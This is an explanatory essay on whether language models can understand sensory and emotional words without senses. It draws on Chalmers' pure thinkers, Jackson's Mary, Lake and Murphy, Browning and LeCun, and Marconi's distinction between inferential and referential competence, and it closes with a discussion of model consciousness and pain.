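The woman who can't smell understands the word "rose". "Fragrant" is a harder case because it is only about smell. She knows that soap and flowers can be fragrant, that people enjoy fragrance and that it fades, but she could not tell whether a room was fragrant without asking someone. Most people would probably say she partly understands the word.

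### Pure thinkers

Chalmers offers an account of what someone like her has and lacks. His starting point is a broader argument than the one about associations, namely that language models cannot think because they have no senses and thinking requires senses. He calls the second premise the *sense-thought thesis*:

no possible being can think at a given moment unless it was able to sense at that moment or earlier.

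The words "or earlier" cover someone who has lost their senses but still thinks. Chalmers also defines sensing broadly. A system qualifies if it receives input from outside, has rich sensory experience, or represents things in a picture-like way, and the bodily senses count too. This broad definition makes the thesis harder to refute, so this is the fairest version to attack.

The thesis may well be true of human beings. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense since birth, and he thinks such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. But an argument about AI works only if the thesis holds for all possible thinkers. Aristotle and Aquinas believed that human thought depends on the senses but that angels think without them.

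Chalmers defines a *pure thinker* as a being that can think but has never been able to sense or even to form mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna held that this man would still affirm his own existence. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers therefore asks us to imagine an AI system with no senses that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

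Such a system seems conceivable. Chalmers argues that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which he calls a *defeater*. One possible defeater is that thinking has a hidden nature. Just as water turned out to be H₂O, thinking might turn out to be a state that only beings with senses can be in. The arithmetic system would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is tied so closely to human beings, and adds that a system that schminks would be on a par with people who think.

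He then looks for a theory that ties all thought to the senses and finds none convincing. Theories that build concepts out of sensory experience explain the concept "red" well but "two" badly. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment makes it plausible that nobody can think about water without some connection to water, but it gives no reason to believe the same about numbers. Chalmers also finds theories that link thought to the body, to action or to tools such as notebooks plausible for some thoughts but much less so for all of them.

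Being able to conceive of something is weak evidence that it is possible. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could easily conceive of water without hydrogen. Chalmers allows for such surprises and admits that his arguments are far from conclusive, so his conclusion depends on the present state of research. Barsalou's theory is also hard to use as proof that a system without senses can't think, since Barsalou makes an exception for AI.

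But the argument about associations concerns words like "rose" and "grief", and proofs about prime numbers are little evidence of understanding those. Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker's thoughts would have limits. It could think "I think, therefore I am" and reason about causes and about laws connecting unknown quantities. It could not fully possess the concepts "red", "painful" or "loud", and arguably not "walking" or "dancing". It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, since nothing would connect it to him.

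Language removes some of these limits. Chalmers imagines a *pure thinker/talker*, which understands and produces language but has no other senses. Sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii" could enable it to think about Obama, much as we can think about people we know only from newspapers. He concludes that a lack of senses would not, by itself, stop language models from thinking or understanding, though he doesn't claim that they are pure thinker/talkers.

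### Mary

Even a pure thinker/talker would only partly possess the concept "red". Chalmers compares such a thinker to Mary, a character the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has used black-and-white books and screens to learn every physical fact about colour, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time.

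Jackson argued that Mary learns what it is like to see red when she leaves the room, and that the physical facts are therefore not all the facts. Other philosophers dispute this, but Chalmers's point here requires only that Mary's concept of red changes. Inside the room, she can use the word "red" knowledgeably because she relies on other speakers and knows how the colours are related. When she leaves, she gains a concept based on the experience of seeing red.

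If Mary took a word association test before she left, she could use her knowledge of people to predict that they will answer "red" with "blood", "fire" or "anger", and how often. Chalmers doubts that a perfect reasoner in her position could answer any new questions after leaving, though she might answer old ones faster. A less perfect reasoner might find some difficult questions about colour easier after leaving.

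If Chalmers is right, what experience adds to a concept may not show up in written answers at all. A model could match people's associations with "red" exactly and still have only part of the concept. When a model fails to match them, the reason could be that it knows too little or reasons badly, since someone with perfect knowledge would match them even without the experience.

People process pictures and words very differently, but a language model receives both as sequences of numbers and handles them in similar ways. Chalmers notes that GPT-4 did about equally well on exams with and without its ability to process images. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, GPT-4 also judged colours about as well from written colour codes as from colour patches. It is therefore unclear why a picture file would give a model the full concept "red" if an exact text description of the same file does not.

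Perhaps neither text nor pictures give a model the concept, or perhaps pictures play a special role in the system that text does not. Chalmers tentatively prefers a third answer, that a text-only model could have sensory representations too if it processed suitable text versions of images. If so, a text-only model would not necessarily lack senses. His suggestion applies to models that process the detailed contents of images in written form, rather than to models that have only read the word "red" in stories.

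### What people do with words

Other critics of language models think the problem extends beyond a few sensory concepts. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, base their argument on what people use words for. They accept that text-based models predict fairly well which words people find similar, so their argument doesn't depend on unusual associations.

In their view, a word points to a concept, which is part of a person's knowledge of the world. Suppose Marjorie tells Todd she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and adds that Fred is her dog. Todd now understands her reason without further explanation, because he knows that someone has to feed dogs and let them out.

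Lake and Murphy list five things that a theory of word meaning must explain. People describe what they perceive, choose words to suit their goals, respond to requests, understand new combinations of words such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs because of what others tell them. One conversation at dinner can involve most of these. For example, someone remarks that a knife is dirty, a relative hands over another, and the first person says they were hoping for a butter knife.

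Lake and Murphy also tested whether learning from pictures supplies what text leaves out. They used a captioning system trained on about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas, each with five captions written by people. It described ordinary scenes well, but it described a car with its bonnet open as having a suitcase on top. They then showed photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers to a separate object-recognition network. It ranked 1,000 possible labels for each photograph, and "umbrella" typically came 181st. The network had learned what umbrellas look like but apparently not what they are for. Lake and Murphy conclude that linking words to visual patterns isn't enough, because pictures don't directly represent functions and goals.

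These systems were tiny by current standards, and a chatbot today would have no difficulty with Marjorie's explanation. Their failures are therefore poor evidence about current models. The umbrella test is still a good one, because it checks whether a system can apply a word to something that has the right function but looks wrong.

The requirement to choose words to suit one's own goals is harder for a chatbot to meet. A chatbot can write "I was hoping for a butter knife", but it has no use for one. Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's argument that many systems built on language models do pursue goals, since feedback changes their behaviour in ways that help them succeed. Butlin thinks they lack desires in a fuller sense, because designers usually supply the goals and the systems don't develop a coherent set of their own. This is a real difference from people, but it has little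 to do with missing senses, since it would apply as much to "Tuesday" as to "knife".

Barsalou's theory connects a lack of senses to a lack of understanding more directly. If understanding "lemon" consists in partly re-enacting the sight, smell and taste of lemons, a model with nothing to re-enact can't understand the word as people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* raises several problems for such theories. You might picture the same scene for "The man stood on the corner" and "The man waited on the corner", but one sentence can be true when the other is false. If you heard that there are three pencils in Anna's mug, you would probably picture them upright, but the sentence would be just as true if they were lying flat.

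Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. Patients with damage to the motor cortex don't seem to have trouble drawing inferences from words about movement, and damage to areas that process sound causes no general difficulty with words about sound. But these patients could move and hear before their injuries, so the findings suggest only that people can understand such words without re-enacting the experience at the time. They don't suggest that people could learn the words without ever having the experience.

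In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and LeCun argue that language is a poor way to store some kinds of knowledge. Reading a musical score differs from hearing a recording, and both differ from being able to play the piece. Language describes objects and their relations well, but it is bad at conveying irregular shapes or the movements that keep a surfer on a wave. They compare a system that learns only from text to a student who repeats a professor's jargon, and to a mirror, which can reflect almost anything and seems deep but is only a centimetre thick.

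Despite this comparison, they accept that predicting text brings "some genuine understanding", because a model can only reliably predict the answers to riddles and word problems if it learns to solve them. They consider this understanding shallow, but they too would reject the conclusion that models have none.

Some of their examples are out of date. They wrote that models could remember about a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. Current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Millière and Buckner note that the best ones solve competition mathematics problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. LeCun has not changed his mind. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told the audience that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

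Success in mathematics is strong evidence against the idea that text gives only a student's grasp of jargon, at least on subjects that people can write down fully. But it doesn't show that a model understands a physical skill like surfing. Chalmers replies to this kind of objection that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt text-only models to control a body, with only brief extra training. The gap between knowing facts about an action and knowing how to do it may therefore be small in these systems. Still, a model that needs extra training before it can act did lack something beforehand, even if it learned quickly.

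### Two kinds of competence

In 1997, the philosopher Diego Marconi distinguished two kinds of competence with words, which describe someone's grasp of a word more precisely than "shallow" or "deep." *Inferential competence* is the ability to relate words to other words, such as giving a definition, finding the word that fits a definition, or knowing that a rose is a flower. *Referential competence* is the ability to apply words to things, such as naming what is in a picture or fetching a rose from the garden.

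Brain damage can impair the ability to apply words to things and largely spare the ability to relate words to each other, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many patients who have trouble naming things they see but can still reason about the words. The opposite pattern is rarer. One stroke patient failed every task that required inferences between words, but could name 23 of 25 common objects on sight. In a study of 61 patients with lesions affecting their language, 14 were better at applying words to things than at relating them to other words.

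This makes it unlikely that the distinction is only a convenient way to sort tasks. But the evidence is mostly about naming things by sight, and it is less clear that the same split exists for hearing or touch. *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing* reports that both kinds of task activated large areas on both sides of the brain, and brain scan results in general have been inconclusive.

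Referential competence is different from reference. Someone who can't recognise an elm has little referential competence with "elm", even though their word still refers to elms. Marconi's distinction also differs from the one Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) draw between *formal* competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) and *functional* competence (understanding and using language in the world). A person could have excellent grammar but very little of either ability Marconi describes.

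Text-only models clearly have inferential competence with many words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* cites their ability to produce definitions, paraphrases and summaries as evidence, and Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason in principle why a model could not learn how words relate to one another. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) compares such models to a person who knows something about aardvarks but cannot point one out.

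The table gives rough judgements for the cases so far:

| Who or what | Word | Relating it to other words | Applying it to things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman born without smell | "fragrant" | Good | Poor without help from others |
| Man who has trouble identifying his feelings | "grief" | Good | Good for other people, poor for himself |
| Text-only model | "rose" | Good | None beyond written descriptions |
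| Multimodal model | "rose" | Good | Good for pictures, none for scent or touch |
| Text-only model | "misspelling" | Good | Good |

The last row is there because text is the one kind of thing a text-only model encounters directly. It can find a misspelling, a sonnet or an insult in front of it, so its referential competence isn't zero. It can also recognise grief in a letter, as a human reader would, and people often recognise others' grief from their writing. In this respect the model does better with emotional words than with words like "rose", although emotions might seem to depend more on having a body.

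Movement is a weak point for both abilities. Models don't match people's ratings of how strongly words involve the torso or the legs, and a multimodal model that can label a photograph of a shrug can't perform the movement. Models also tend to leave feelings out of lists, but this is a smaller problem because they rate feelings well when asked to.

Inferential competence also depends on reliability. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variations of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Someone who understands "kilogram" should be able to answer however the question is worded. Millière and Buckner also consider it unclear whether the statistical patterns that models learn amount to the inferential relations that, on some theories, give concepts their meaning, or only imitate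 them. If the patterns are only an imitation, the "Good" entries for models describe only performance.

Søgaard (2025) takes a more favorable view of models, arguing that both plain language models and chatbots have inferential and referential meaning. He sorts positions in the debate by which systems they credit with meaning, whether that meaning is inferential or referential, and what they say gives words their reference. He finds that people have defended only five of the sixteen possible combinations, and his own position is a sixth. But he is asking which kinds of meaning to attribute to a system, and a system could have referential meaning without being able to pick out a rose. His conclusion is therefore compatible with the gaps in the table.

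Given Marconi's distinction, the original argument's conclusion is too strong. A text-only model is good at relating "rose" to other words but can hardly apply it to roses. If understanding requires both abilities, the model doesn't understand the word, but that is because it can't apply it to roses. Its associations, like a definition it had written, would be useful for judging how well it relates words but nearly useless for judging whether it could find a rose.

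### Understanding "pain" and being in pain

Feeling pain is different from either kind of competence, and people can feel pain without having either. A newborn baby can be in pain but has no associations with the word "pain". Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, but they can still learn that burns hurt, that people in pain cry out, and that "agony" is worse than "ache", so they could give ordinary ratings and associations.

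So a model's associations with "pain" don't show whether it can suffer. Even a perfect match with people's associations could come from text written by people who have been in pain, or from the norms themselves. Strange associations wouldn't rule out suffering in a model any more than they do in the baby. A model's statements about itself don't settle the question either, since developers train models in how to talk about their own feelings.

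Many people draw conclusions from conversation anyway. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. When a human stranger talks fluently about feelings, that is good evidence of feelings because we already know that people feel things and that their words usually come from those feelings. Both points are in dispute for language models.

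Researchers who study consciousness therefore look at how a system works. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some philosophers and scientists think consciousness depends on the processes of living bodies, so no program on a silicon chip would have it. Others think a machine could be conscious but that current models lack features that the leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states and a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the system. They think future systems could have these features. Because the theories conflict, the consensus is a judgement of what is likely and could change.

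Chalmers's account suggests that if a model did feel pain, it might possess the concept "painful" more fully than it could from reading alone. But like Mary after she leaves the room, it might still give the same written answers.
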